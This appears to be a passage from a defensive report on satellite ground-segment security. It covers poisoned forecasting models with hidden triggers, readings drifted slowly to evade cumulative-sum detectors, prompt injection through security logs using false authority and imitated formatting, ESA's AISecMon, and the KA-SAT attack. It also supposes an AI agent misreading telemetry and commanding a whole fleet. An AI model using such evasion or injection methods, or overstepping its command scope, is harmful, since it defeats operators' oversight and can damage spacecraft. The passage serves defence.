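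A correct response does not authenticate the rest of the telemetry. An attacker with a second dish could receive the satellite's real frames, keep the random number, change the battery temperature and retransmit the frames at higher power. Encrypting the command would stop the attacker from reading the number on the uplink, but not from copying it from an unencrypted response.

A command with a physical effect gives the operator more readings to compare. Switching on a small heater should raise the current immediately and the temperature over the next few minutes. An attacker would have to fake both changes convincingly without contradicting the other readings.

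An intruder in the control centre could see the test command before it was sent and fabricate the result. Malicious software on board could also fabricate the result. When operators switched the star tracker on or off, SOLO reported the state they had asked for, not the real one.

### What to do for an old satellite

Many satellites in orbit will never authenticate their telemetry, because nobody can add the necessary hardware or software. Abbasi and colleagues say that defences against jamming and spoofing need more research. Operators can still make an attack harder by changing only the ground segment.

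Salkield and colleagues suggest in their link study that a station with a large dish add a plain antenna beside it as an inexpensive way to detect spoofing. A satellite's signal is normally too weak for the plain antenna to pick up. An attacker off to the side must transmit strongly enough to overcome the dish's rejection of signals from that direction, so the plain antenna picks up the attacker's signal easily. An attacker with a drone in the dish's main beam could use much less power and might go undetected.

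The station should also record signal strength and compare it with the value expected for the satellite's position. A sudden rise of 3 dB or more would be suspicious. An attacker might avoid such a rise by waiting until the satellite is low or rain has weakened its signal.

Before sending a command that is hard to reverse, controllers could compare the telemetry that prompted it with readings from a second station, or wait until the satellite passes over a different station. An attacker would then have to be in more than one place. The random number test adds some protection against replayed recordings if the satellite has a suitable command.

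Small teams have fewer options. A university that uses a Yagi, the rod-shaped antenna common on rooftops, cannot rely on the plain antenna method because a Yagi is much less directional than a large dish. It could instead compare its frames with those from SatNOGS, an open-source network of ground stations, if one of those stations received the same pass.

None of these checks should automatically delete telemetry, because an attacker could then trigger false alarms to hide a real fault. The software should keep suspicious readings and mark them as unconfirmed, both for controllers and for any AI tools. If a battery might be failing and there is no time to wait for another station, the team needs a response that is safe whether the reading is true or false, such as switching off a non-essential instrument.

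## False telemetry as input to AI: anomaly detectors and language-model analysts

False telemetry that a ground station does not catch goes on to the software that interprets it. Anomaly detectors flag unusual readings, and language models summarise them or suggest a cause. An attacker can feed false data to either, and can also tamper with the data a detector uses to learn what is normal.

### Which uses of machine learning look most exposed

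Shigol, Peled and colleagues ranked these risks in *Risk Assessment for ML-Based Applications in Satellite Systems*, a paper from the SpaceSec workshop of February 2026. They mapped known attacks to satellite uses of machine learning, on board and on the ground, and scored five uses in detail with a method called FRAME. It combines how feasible an attack is against a particular system, how much harm it would do, and how often similar attacks have succeeded in published experiments. For satellites, they added weights for how easily an attacker could reach the model:

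| Factor | Weights, from most to least exposed |
|---|---|
| Where the model runs | User equipment 1.0, ground 0.7, payload 0.4, satellite bus 0.1 |
| Orbit | Low 1.0, medium 0.8, geostationary 0.7 |
| Owner | Private or research 0.8, commercial 0.5, government 0.2 |

The weights are rough judgements for comparison, not measured probabilities, and the paper gives no formula for combining them. Each score below is an average over the five highest-ranked attacks on one use.

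| Use | Where the model runs | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping radio beams | On board | 8.6–9.4 |
| Allocating frequencies | On board in the text, on the ground in the chart | 8.9 |
| Detecting radio interference | Network operations centre on the ground | 7.4–8.7 |
| Avoiding jamming | On board | 6.5–7.3 |
| Detecting faults in telemetry | Not specified | 6.3–7.2 |

The interference detector is therefore the most exposed of the uses that clearly belong to the ground segment. It checks raw radio samples from satellites for anomalies, so anyone with a transmitter can influence its input. The paper's abstract instead describes anti-jamming and telemetry fault detection as "especially vulnerable", although they have the lowest scores. The ranking is not based on attacks on models, and the differences between scores are too uncertain to settle which system an operator should protect first.

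The ranking of attack types is more consistent. Poisoning, in which an attacker alters the data a model learns from, ranked above evasion, which alters the data a trained model analyses. One kind of poisoning was among the top five attacks for four of the five uses, with an average score of 8.42. When Shigol and colleagues varied their weights, attacks of this kind stayed at the top.

### A pattern hidden in spacecraft telemetry

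An ESA-funded competition has shown that poisoning can work on models trained with real spacecraft telemetry, though these models forecast future readings rather than detect anomalies. Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2026) describe in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* how they planted hidden patterns and how well other people could find them.

The forecasting model was N-HiTS, a type of neural network that ESA's operations centre is considering for operational use. It was trained on three telemetry channels from 14 years of an ESA mission, with readings averaged over ten-minute steps, which gave 736,417 steps. The model reads 400 steps, almost three days of telemetry, and forecasts the next 400.

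The team then made 45 new versions by training the model further. For 44 of them, they first added a secret pattern, 75 steps long, at regular intervals to part of the training data. The other version was a clean control. The poisoned models learned this behaviour:

f(X + T) ≈ f(X) + T

Here X is normal telemetry, T is the secret pattern and f is the model's forecast. When the telemetry contains the pattern, the model forecasts that the pattern will appear again. Otherwise its forecasts are almost the same as the clean model's, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the tampering.

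The altered segment made up one-thirtieth of the dataset, or about five and a half months of telemetry. Forging that much by radio would take a long time, but an intruder with access to the archive could change it all at once. *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (2025), the competition's original description, notes that operators must retrain such models regularly, which gives an attacker repeated opportunities. The 44 successful cases don't show how often the attack works, because the team discarded patterns that the model did not respond to properly.

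Kotowski and colleagues warn that an attacker could make a model predict that a past event is about to recur. In the worst case, these predictions could repeatedly send a spacecraft into safe mode, a protective state in which it stops normal work. That would happen only if a person or software acted on them.

The same behaviour suggests a risk to anomaly detection. Many detectors compare each reading with a forecast and raise an alarm when the two differ too much. If a poisoned model forecasts the attacker's pattern, telemetry containing that pattern would look normal to the detector. The competition's description lists anomaly detection among the uses that ESA's operations engineers consider at risk from poisoning.

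Competitors had to reconstruct the patterns from the models alone, and 217 teams took part. The winner's average error was 4.4% of each pattern's range, compared with 17.3% for answering that there was no pattern. Only half the teams did better than 17.3%. The winning program took 13 hours to examine all 45 models, which is acceptable for a check before a new model goes into service. But the competitors knew how long the patterns were and what they made the model do, and they had the clean model for comparison. An operator checking a supplier's model may have none of this.

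### A reading that drifts slowly

An attacker without access to the training data can still evade detection by changing a reading so gradually that no single value looks wrong. This works well against fixed limits, which many spacecraft monitoring systems still rely on, according to *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (2026).

Suppose a battery's temperature is normally 20 °C, with a standard deviation of 1 °C. An attacker makes the reading 0.1 °C too high at the first sample, 0.2 °C too high at the second, and so on. If the reading doesn't otherwise vary, it reaches a limit of three standard deviations, or 23 °C, at sample 30.

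A cumulative sum can detect the drift sooner because it adds up small deviations:

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + zₙ − 0.5)

Here zₙ is how far reading n lies above its normal average, in standard deviations, and S starts at zero. The 0.5 allows for harmless variation. The software raises an alarm when S exceeds 5.

| Sample | Shift in the reading | Added to the sum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
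| 6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 14 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 5.5 |

The alarm comes at sample 15, when the temperature is 1.5 °C too high. A second sum with the sign reversed would detect a downward drift.

Real readings are noisy, which narrows the advantage. If the noise is normally distributed and independent between readings, there is a better than even chance that a single high reading will cross the ordinary limit by sample 19.

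Noise also causes false alarms. Under the same assumptions, the cumulative sum raises one about every 930 samples. With a sample every 30 seconds, that is about one every eight hours for a single parameter, or two a minute on a spacecraft with 1,000 monitored parameters, which no control team could investigate. Raising the alarm level from 5 to 10 cuts the spacecraft's rate to roughly one every 70 minutes, and in the noise-free example it delays detection only from sample 15 to sample 19.

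Successive readings on a real satellite are not independent, because a battery warms and cools with every orbit. The software would have to subtract this expected cycle first, or the sum would rise during the warm part of every orbit.

Learned models can account for such cycles, but they also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that retrains every month and adjusts its alarm threshold to limit false alarms. On telemetry from two ESA missions, it scored about 0.70 out of 1 on F0.5, a measure that combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of anomalies found and gives more weight to the first. A detector would score 0.70 if, for example, 80% of its alarms were real and it found 47% of the anomalies.

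### When the attacker knows the rule

An attacker who knows the cumulative sum's allowance can stop the drift at 0.5 standard deviations. Without noise, the sum stays at zero. If the attacker leaves the natural noise in the reading, the sum exceeds 5 after about 38 samples on average, so they would have to smooth the reading or calculate the sum and keep it low. An operator could look for a reading that has become unusually steady, but an attacker who knew about that check could add carefully chosen noise.

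An error of half a degree in a battery's temperature reading hardly matters by itself, but it matters more if the detector regularly relearns what is normal. An attacker who added half a standard deviation (0.5 °C) each month could move the baseline by 6 °C in a year, while each reading stayed close to the latest average. This is an inference about retraining in general, and Alcarria and colleagues did not test such an attack on their detector. A fixed limit based on the battery's design would not move with the data.

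Hiding a real fault can be even easier. If the battery is overheating and an attacker keeps sending a believable 20 °C, neither the fixed limit nor the cumulative sum has anything to detect. The operator's only clue would be that the temperature doesn't fit other readings, such as a high charging current.

*Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (2026) examines this problem on a hydraulic test rig with 17 measurement channels. It counts an attack as successful if it turns a correct diagnosis into a falsely reassuring one without raising an alarm, for example by making a worn cooler appear fully efficient. One of its detectors learns which combinations of readings rarely vary and raises an alarm when they do. The attacker looks for a change that affects the diagnosis as much as possible while disturbing those combinations as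 little as possible.

The same approach should apply to satellites, since their readings are also related. The more related channels an attacker can alter, the easier it is to keep the false readings consistent. Comparing readings therefore protects best when at least one reaches the operator by a route the attacker does not control.

### Hostile text in security logs

Language models are also open to prompt injection through the data they read. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested this with security logs, which record logins, web requests and similar events. Attackers can put their own text into these logs, for instance by trying to log in with a made-up user name, which the server may record exactly as typed.

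For each test, Pandey and Bhujang generated 200 log entries, 120 of which described attacks. They added a short hostile text to each of those 120, then asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to classify the entries, summarise them or recommend a response.

They tried four kinds of hostile text. Direct orders to ignore earlier instructions never made the model classify an attack as harmless, and text disguised as encoded data had no effect on any task. False claims of authority and imitations of the log's own formatting worked much better:

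| Defence | False authority, when classifying | Imitated formatting, when summarising | Average over all texts and tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 27% |
| Fields marked as untrusted data | 15% | 75% | 17% |
| Marked fields and a keyword filter | 22% | 27% | 13% |
| Marked fields and a fixed choice of answers | 33% | 38% | 12% |

Each percentage is the share of malicious entries for which the hostile text succeeded. Differences of less than about seven to nine percentage points could be due to chance, but most gaps between no defence and the other conditions are much larger. When the model was restricted to fixed answers, the text could still influence which one it chose, and false claims of authority led it to recommend no action for 20% of the attacks.

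The undefended summaries are the most worrying result for anyone who wants a model to write shift reports. When they failed, they usually left the attack out, played it down or concluded that no response was needed. They hardly ever labelled an attack as harmless, so software that searched for an explicit wrong label would have missed almost all of these failures.

Pandey and Bhujang tested one model on artificial logs. Their attacker could not see the model's answers and try again, and the model had no tools that could do further harm. Their simulator, based on earlier research, predicted that direct orders would succeed 92% of the time against an undefended classifier, but the real model followed none. Such large differences in results between models are a good reason not to apply their percentages to newer ones.

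### Text that spacecraft data can carry

Extending these findings to satellites is an inference, since Pandey and Bhujang tested no spacecraft data. The success rates could be quite different, but the same route exists wherever a language model reads text that an attacker could have written:

| Data | Who might be able to put text in it |
|---|---|
| Onboard event messages | Someone with malicious software on board, or a forger if the downlink is not authenticated |
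| Names of files on the satellite | Anyone allowed to create files there, such as a guest experimenter |
| Logs from the mission control system | Anyone who can reach a login page or submit a request |
| Operator notes and shift journals | Staff, contractors, or an intruder using their accounts |
| Trouble tickets | Anyone whose email or attachment becomes part of the ticket |

Event messages are short sentences that onboard software sends when something happens, such as a unit restarting. A message's authentication code also covers any text that an onboard program copied from elsewhere, so the text may be untrustworthy even though the message comes from the spacecraft.

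OPS-SAT PRETTY, the satellite that started Doom in response to a spoken phrase, sent its transcripts back to the ground, so a stranger's words could travel up to the satellite and back down as text. If a language model had summarised the transcripts for the control team, anyone with a suitable radio could have tried to give the model instructions. Noise would have made this difficult, and nobody has reported such an attempt.

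An attacker who controls a purely numeric field, such as a battery temperature, can make the battery look cold but can't write instructions to the model. Given that false reading, a model that follows its operator's instructions perfectly will still recommend switching on the heater. Keyword filters and warnings about untrusted text don't help, because the attack contains no hostile text.

This distinction holds only when the software treats the field as a number. Some telemetry parameters contain text, and a memory dump can yield almost any text when software displays its bytes as characters. Labels such as "ON" and "OFF" usually come from the mission database, which maps raw numbers to words, so someone who can edit the database could replace a label with a longer message.

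### ESA's monitoring platform

ESA also wants to use AI to find attackers, and a consortium led by Telespazio Germany developed a platform for the agency called AISecMon. *AI-based Security Monitoring for Space* (Roberts, Franke and colleagues, 2025) describes the platform. Unlike ordinary telemetry monitoring, which looks for faults, AISecMon is meant to find signs of an attack, if possible before any spacecraft reading changes.

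The data collected for one operational ESA mission include telemetry, the commands sent to the spacecraft, command schedules, orbit information, and logs from the mission control and file transfer systems. The design merges most of these into one timeline. A command appears when the ground releases it and again when the spacecraft should execute it, while a telemetry packet appears when the spacecraft creates it and again when the ground receives it. A model could then learn, for example, which telemetry normally follows a given command.

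The mission's data contained no known attacks, so the models had to learn from normal operations alone. To test them, the team connected a copy of the mission control system to the detailed simulator that operators use for training. A separate computer carried out attacks or reproduced their effects. It tried large numbers of passwords, altered command schedules, sent commands from a rogue ground station and jammed the link. The test data recorded when each attack began and ended, and any alarm in that period counted as a detection.

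The results published in May 2025 cover only the mission control system's logs. The first method grouped log messages with similar content and looked for unusual sequences of groups. It failed, raising many alarms on data without attacks and almost none during the attacks shown.

The second method worked better. It converts each log message into an embedding, as DLR's agent does with passages from its knowledge base, and measures the distance to the most similar message from normal operations. A large distance means the system has never logged anything like it. With a suitable threshold, the method detected the password guessing, the jamming of telemetry reception and the execution of commands from an altered schedule. Roberts and colleagues report few false alarms on normal data, although the scores rose sharply at the start of each satellite contact. They had not yet chosen a final threshold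 and do not give a detection rate.

AISecMon would probably not have detected the false battery temperature. For telemetry, the planned models use descriptive information, such as packet types and times, but not the spacecraft's measurements, so they could not distinguish a forged temperature in an otherwise normal packet from a true one. They could still detect a packet that arrived at the wrong time or a gap in the sequence numbers. *Silent Subversion* likewise suggests watching for suspicious message rates, which could expose malicious software on board if it sends extra packets.

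The successful method also judges each message separately, so an attacker who used only familiar commands in a harmful order might go undetected. Operators can reduce false alarms by adding a harmless message to the set of normal ones. Before an attack, an attacker could cause the same strange but harmless message repeatedly until an operator marked it as normal. Both weaknesses are inferences from the published design.

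In May 2025 the team was finishing the platform and planned to test more advanced methods, including LogLLM, an anomaly detector based on language models. Some log entries contain text from outsiders, so those tests should include hostile text as well as unusual events. The embedding method does not follow instructions, but an attacker might still be able to word an entry to resemble a normal one.

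### Using AI on telemetry that may be false

An operator should keep the raw frames the station received, with their authentication codes and arrival times, in storage that the AI cannot change. Controllers can then check whether a summary left something out or a calibration curve changed a reading. If someone has poisoned the training data, the operator can remove the affected months and retrain the model. Shigol and colleagues also recommend keeping earlier versions of each model, so that the operator can restore one from before the tampering.

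Every item that the AI reads should have a record of its origin, including which station received it, whether the frame passed authentication, and which person or program wrote any text. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) similarly separates cloud log fields that the provider generates from fields that a visitor supplies. Its investigation tool groups events using only the provider's fields. The paper also specifies that software should shorten the visitor's text and mark it as data before a language model reads it, but the prototype does not do this. The security log tests showed that a model may ignore such marks, so fixed software should also use the record of origin. For instance, it could exclude unauthenticated readings from the evidence for a command.

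Fixed limit checks should keep running alongside any AI detector. They should use the original readings, and their alarms should go straight to the controllers, not through a model that could leave them out. The AI must not have permission to change the limits. These checks won't detect a forged reading that stays within its limits, but they do protect against a poisoned model, a baseline that has drifted and a summary influenced by hostile text.

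The most important rule is that one telemetry source should never both trigger and justify a command that could do serious damage. Suppose a forged gyroscope reading makes a satellite appear to be spinning. The detector raises an alarm, a language model diagnoses a spin from the same reading, and the command gate permits a thruster firing because that reading meets its requirement for a high rotation rate. All three programs relied on the same forged reading, so their agreement does not confirm the spin.

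The gate should therefore require evidence that the attacker would have to falsify separately. The sun sensor and solar panel readings that JAXA recommended after losing Hitomi help against a faulty gyroscope. But a forger could change all three readings together if they come down on the same unauthenticated link. A second ground station could measure whether the satellite's signal rises and fades as it would if the antenna were turning. If the signal does not change that way, the thruster command should wait.

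## A network managed by a contractor: the KA-SAT attack of 2022

On 24 February 2022, attackers disabled tens of thousands of customer modems on KA-SAT, a satellite broadband network that serves Europe and parts of the Middle East. They broke into the system that manages the modems and used its ordinary functions to disable them. Viasat, an American company, owned the satellite, but a contractor ran the network on the ground. There is no sign that AI was involved, but an AI system with permission to manage a whole fleet of modems could do similar damage by mistake.

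### Who ran what

Viasat had bought KA-SAT from the satellite company Eutelsat less than a year earlier. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), its incident report, explains that the purchase closed in April 2021. Skylogic, a Eutelsat subsidiary, went on operating the ground segment for Viasat under a transition agreement that was due to end later in 2022. Responsibility for the network was therefore divided:

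| Party | Role in February 2022 |
|---|---|
| Viasat | Owned the satellite and the ground infrastructure, sold broadband wholesale, and directly managed service for government and mobility customers |
| Skylogic | Ran the ground network, including the part that served the modems under attack |
| Independent distributors | Sold the service, mainly to households, and dealt with the customers |

### The night of the attack

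At about 6 p.m. on 23 February, someone tried several times to log in to a VPN, which lets staff reach an internal network from outside. The attempts failed, but hours later the attacker found a login that worked. Mark Colaluca, Viasat's chief information security officer, gave this account at a conference in 2023, according to CyberScoop's *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault*. Viasat's incident report attributes the breach to a misconfiguration in the VPN equipment. Both accounts could be true, since a misconfigured VPN may accept a login it should refuse. Aerospace America notes that a Johns Hopkins University study and an independent examination of an attacked modem also identify the VPN as the way in.

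From there the attackers moved through the trusted management network to the part used to operate the service. At 0302 UTC, modems in Ukraine began flooding the network with traffic, which made it hard for other modems to stay online. Staff at Viasat and Skylogic forced the flooding modems off, but others took their place. Meanwhile, the number of connected modems slowly fell.

At about 0415 UTC, modems across Europe began dropping off the network in much larger numbers. This continued for some 45 minutes, and the modems did not try to reconnect. The attackers had used management commands to overwrite data in memory that the modems needed to get onto the network. Colaluca put the number disabled at 40,000 to 45,000 of the 110,000 to 120,000 modems on the network.

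The attackers also sent Viasat's servers more than 100,000 requests within five minutes, so a modem that lost its connection could not reconnect. These requests continued for several weeks after the invasion.

The UK, the EU, the US and other allies blamed Russia for the attack on 10 May 2022. In the UK government's *Russia behind cyber-attack with Europe-wide impact an hour before Ukraine invasion*, the National Cyber Security Centre calls Russian responsibility "almost certain", and the government says it believes the Ukrainian military was the primary target. The EU's declaration, reprinted in CDE Almería's *EU strongly condemns Russian cyber operations against Ukraine* (2022), accuses Russia of using the attack to facilitate its invasion.

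### Wind turbines and replacement modems

The German manufacturer Enercon lost remote monitoring and control of 5,800 wind turbines in central Europe, with a total capacity of 11 gigawatts, according to Reuters' *Satellite outage knocks out thousands of Enercon's wind turbines* (2022). Evwind reported at the time that the turbines kept producing electricity in automatic mode. Grid operators could still control them by other routes, and Germany's cybersecurity agency told Handelsblatt that it expected no effect on grid stability, according to Power Technology.

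Enercon had lost its service link, and restoring it took weeks. By 22 March, 677 wind farms were back online and 618 were not, according to Windfair's *ENERCON regains control of more than 50% of captured turbines after disruption*. Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online following disruption* reports 1,217 wind farms back online by 19 April. Enercon replaced damaged hardware and moved some sites to mobile networks. Many wind farms had no backup link, and the company then began to offer one.

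Statements conflict on whether the modems could be repaired. The British announcement quotes Viasat as saying that they "cannot be repaired", while Viasat's incident report says that a factory reset restores them fully. A Viasat official told Air Force Magazine that every modem could recover with a software update, but many could no longer get online to download it, so someone had to visit the customer or send a new modem. Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 new modems to distributors by 30 March.

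### How the division affected the response

Viasat owned the network, but its staff had to work with those of its contractor, Skylogic, to diagnose the attack while it was happening. Officials told Air Force Magazine that the management network the attackers had entered also served other Eutelsat networks. Its security therefore depended on arrangements that Viasat had not designed for its own use.

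Some Ukrainian military users had bought their service through distributors, and one official said Viasat did not necessarily know who these customers were or how they used the service. This would have made it hard for the company to decide whose modem to restore first. Replacement modems also went through the distributors, some of whom passed them on immediately while others still had them in their warehouses weeks later.

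Viasat's chairman, Mark Dankberg, said in Aviation Week's *Commercial Satellite Industry Prepares For More Cyberattacks* (2022) that KA-SAT was vulnerable because its handover was still in progress. One of the company's officials also claimed that the controls on Viasat's own networks would have stopped the attack. Government and mobility customers on the same satellite were unaffected, which gives the claim some support, but the company had an obvious interest in making it.

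The contractor may not deserve all the blame, since CyberScoop describes the VPN as one that Viasat administrators used. In Via Satellite's *Viasat Hack Still Dominates Cybersecurity Discussions A Year Later* (2023), Mike Regan of the Telecommunications Industry Association asked why the VPN had no multi-factor authentication, which would have required more than a password. An owner can ask a contractor that question before signing an agreement and have the answer tested.

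An owner in Viasat's position could also ask for a live copy of the contractor's management log and a way to suspend fleet-wide changes without the contractor's help. The ability to suspend changes needs careful protection, because an intruder who gained it could block repairs. Control is divided in the same way when an operator rents antennas or cloud services.

### What the attackers did not reach

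Nobody has published evidence that the attackers compromised the KA-SAT satellite or its command link. Viasat reported no evidence that they had impaired or compromised the satellite or its supporting ground infrastructure. Viasat's report is the owner's own account, but other customers continued to receive service through the satellite during the attack, which would have been unlikely if the attackers had damaged it.

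The attack is still relevant to spacecraft commanding because the harmful commands came from the real management system. A modem has to accept changes from that system, since the operator uses it to keep the modem working with the satellite. Viasat has not explained how the modems checked where a command came from, but a check on the sender would probably have passed, as it would for a satellite that received a harmful telecommand with a valid authentication code.

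An intruder with access to a constellation's mission control system could similarly send one harmful command to hundreds of satellites. Recovery would be much harder, because replacement satellites would have to be launched, whereas replacement modems can be shipped to distributors.

### Four limits and what they would have saved

Limits on what one account could do, and how quickly, would have reduced the damage whoever was using it. The rules below are hypothetical, and the estimates come from Viasat's timeline:

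| Limit | Example of a rule | Likely effect on 24 February | How an attacker could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | Change at most 500 modems an hour | About 1,000 modems lost between 0302 and 0500 UTC | Start earlier and go unnoticed |
| Scope | One account can change modems in one country only | Damage confined to that country | Steal several accounts |
| Batch size | At most 100 modems per command | Little by itself, since 400 commands would reach 40,000 modems | Use a script |
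| Staged release | Change 100 modems, then wait until they reconnect | About 100 modems lost | Use a command with a delayed effect |

A rate limit is useful because it works before anyone notices a problem. On the night of the attack, staff were busy with a flood of traffic, which looked like an innocent explanation for modems dropping offline. Whether halting all management commands at 0415 could have saved many modems depends on when the attackers sent theirs, which is not public. Viasat says the commands ran on many modems simultaneously, yet the modems dropped offline over 45 minutes. Reversemode (2022), an independent researcher's site, mentions a user whose modem failed at about 0800 UTC, so a halt might have saved at least some.

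Viasat's network was already partitioned, which confined the damage to one consumer section, separate from those for government and mobility users. Dividing that section further by country could have kept an attack on Ukraine from reaching German wind farms, but it would not have protected Ukraine, which was probably the main target.

Rate limits have the same weakness, because they protect a chosen victim less than they protect bystanders. Attackers limited to 1,000 modems would choose the ones that mattered most, and the Ukrainian military may not have needed many more than that. Colaluca said that the later flood of requests seemed to have specific targets.

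A staged release needs a rule for when to stop. Suppose that 1% of modems go offline in any half hour for harmless reasons. The operator would then expect to lose one modem in a first group of 100. If the software stops the release when six or more fail to come back online, it would wrongly stop fewer than one harmless release in 1,000, assuming that modems fail independently. A command that erased the modems' settings would disable nearly the whole group and trigger the rule at once. The first group should include every type of modem, because a command that is harmless to one model may disable another.

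The traffic flood would also have triggered this rule, since it knocked healthy modems offline. That would have helped during the attack, but it could have blocked the updates meant to bring modems back during the recovery. The operator needs an override for such cases, and for urgent security fixes that can't wait for several stages, but using it should require two people.

These limits would have failed if the attackers could have raised them, so a separate machine that ordinary management accounts cannot change has to enforce them, much as a command gate runs outside the AI whose proposals it checks. The modem could also limit the damage by keeping a protected copy of its last working settings and restoring them if it failed to reconnect within 15 minutes. It would not need to judge whether a command was malicious, but the protection would fail if the same commands could erase the copy.

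### The same limits for an AI system

An intruder, a misled AI agent and a careless engineer can all send the same wrong command to a thousand satellites. Limits on the rate and scope of commands apply regardless of who sent them or why. This makes the limits useful for containing AI, since operators often can't predict how a model will fail.

Suppose an AI system that manages the power settings of 1,000 satellites misreads a batch of telemetry and tries to switch off a heater on all of them. With fleet-wide permission and no limits, it could queue the command for every satellite within seconds, and each would receive it at its next contact. A staged release would send the command to two satellites on the first day, 20 on the second, 200 on the third and the remaining 778 on the fourth. If the first day showed that the heater was necessary, only two satellites would have gone cold.

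The limit has to count satellites rather than requests, and it should cover all requests of one kind from all automated accounts over a fixed period. With a limit of 20 satellites per request, an agent could make 50 requests and change all 1,000, even without intending to evade the rule. Five agents with a daily limit of 20 satellites each could change 100 in a day.

Fixed software or a person should decide whether the first group is healthy enough for the release to continue, because the AI could misread the results just as it misread the original telemetry.

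Waiting a day does not reveal every mistake. An error in settings that satellites use only in an emergency, like Hitomi's thruster settings, could pass every stage unnoticed, so the operator would still need to simulate those settings first. Some commands are also too urgent to stage, but a collision-avoidance manoeuvre normally involves one satellite, so a limit of a few satellites an hour would rarely delay it.

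### What Viasat has changed

Viasat's most significant change was to take over full control of network operations from the contractor, according to Phil Mar, the chief technology officer of its government business, in Via Satellite's *Three Years Post KA-SAT Attack, Viasat Exec Talks Lessons Learned on Cybersecurity* (2025). He says the company also replaced the network's entire ground segment, divided the network more strictly, and restricted administrators' access to the systems that manage modems. Mar wants incident exercises to include every department that would take part in a real response, not only a small technical team.

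These measures address how the attackers got in and moved through the network. Mar does not mention limits on how many modems one account can change, although Viasat has kept many details private and may have added some. The company has remained a target. In 2025, after a report linked it to a Chinese espionage campaign against telecommunications companies, it confirmed unauthorised access through a compromised device and said it had found no evidence of impact on customers.

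The newest measure uses AI. AP's *AI-assisted tool helped secure satellite communication system after 2022 Russian hacking* (2026) describes Argo, a product from the security company Atalanta that analyses software and connected systems for weaknesses. It combines AI with formal methods, which use mathematical proof to establish what a program can and cannot do. A proof can cover every input, whereas ordinary testing tries only a selection and can miss the one that causes harm. However, the proof covers only the properties specified, and it applies only if the mathematical model matches the real system. For example, a proof about the modem software would not reveal a stolen VPN login unless the model included the VPN and its accounts.

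Nick Saunders, Viasat's chief of cyber strategy, says the technology hardens the network against future attacks and produces the mathematics to support that claim. He dates the work with Atalanta to the past year, so it came well after the recovery from the attack. The other specific claims come from Atalanta, which sells the product. Speaking about the technology in general, Greg Shannon, chief cybersecurity scientist at the Idaho National Laboratory, expects such tools to become standard in "a decade or two". AP reports no independent check of the results at Viasat, and neither company seems to have published the proofs.

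## Rented ground stations, cloud hosting and hosted AI models

Two American Earth-observation satellites, Landsat-7 and Terra, had unexplained interference at least four times in 2007 and 2008. In 2011 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, suggested that someone had attacked the satellites' control systems. Drafts of its report pointed to a commercial ground station in Svalbard, in the Norwegian Arctic. Nobody has proved that an attack took place, and the station's owner denied it.

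The contractor in the KA-SAT attack managed customers' modems, whereas a rented ground station relays commands to the spacecraft itself. Operators now also rent cloud servers and AI models. The harm a supplier could do depends mainly on who holds the cryptographic keys and who runs mission control.

### Terra, Landsat-7 and the station in Svalbard

SpaceRef's *2011 Report to Congress* (2011) reproduces the Commission's account of the four events:

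| Date | Satellite | Length of interference | What the Commission reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 October 2007 | Landsat-7 | 12 minutes or more | Nobody discovered it until after the event of July 2008 |
| 20 June 2008 | Terra | 2 minutes or more | Someone completed every step needed to command the satellite but sent no commands |
| 23 July 2008 | Landsat-7 | 12 minutes or more | Someone completed some of the steps |
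| 22 October 2008 | Terra | 9 minutes or more | Someone completed every step but sent no commands |

The Commission does not explain what these steps were. Someone with a transmitter might have made Terra's receiver lock onto a false signal, or an intruder might have reached the command screen in a control centre. Link authentication would help against the transmitter but not the intruder, so the public account is too vague to show which defence failed, if any did.

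NASA confirmed two suspicious events with Terra, and the US Geological Survey confirmed two anomalous events with Landsat-7, but neither agency blamed China. The Geological Survey did not know where the interference came from, according to Earth Imaging Journal's *NASA Earth Observation Satellites Hacked by China?*. General Robert Kehler, who led US Strategic Command, said the military could not attribute the events and lacked enough detail. China's foreign ministry called the draft report untrue, according to Redmond Magazine's *China Asserts No Involvement in US Satellite Hacks* (2011).

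Kongsberg Satellite Services (KSAT), which runs the Svalbard station, said it had checked its security systems and found no sign of unauthorised access. The Register's *Inside the mysterious US satellite hacking case* (2011) prints its full statement. KSAT said that it sometimes used the internet to deliver payload data to customers, and that nobody could reach a NASA satellite from its systems. The Commission removed the station from its final report because, a KSAT spokesman said, the allegations were unsubstantiated.

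In *Hacked Satellites?* (2011), Laura Grego, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, found very little evidence for the Commission's suspicions. She noted that the Landsat website listed Svalbard as a backup station for commanding Landsat-7. The station was therefore on a possible command path, but this does not necessarily contradict KSAT, because a station can relay a customer's commands without being able to create its own.

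Grego also pointed out that KSAT offered command and telemetry services for more than 60 satellites, yet the Commission did not say whether any of the others had similar events. Trouble with several satellites would have suggested a problem at the station. NASA told her that nobody had sent commands to Terra, taken or manipulated data, or caused damage. She thought a software fault or an operator's mistake might explain the events.

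Grego's argument that Landsat-7 and Terra were poor targets is weaker. Both collected low-resolution images that were already widely available, so an attacker had little to gain from controlling them. But an attacker might practise on a satellite that its owner guards less closely. The Commission's case against China rested on a resemblance to Chinese military writings, which Grego traces to one book by an academic whom a colleague of hers considered marginal.

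The first Landsat-7 event, whatever its cause, went unnoticed for nine months. A customer who learns of a problem that late needs both the station's logs from the time and the satellite's own record of the signals it received. If the contract lets the station delete its logs after 90 days, the customer may have only the satellite's record.

### What the UK study asked and found

Ground station as a service (GSaaS) means renting antenna time and related processing. The UK Government's *Cyber risks of cloud computing in the ground segment* (2025) examines GSaaS provided through a cloud platform. For the report, the consultancy Actica interviewed 25 organisations between January and March 2025, 13 from industry, six from government and six from universities. It then presented its interim findings to a workshop of 33 people.

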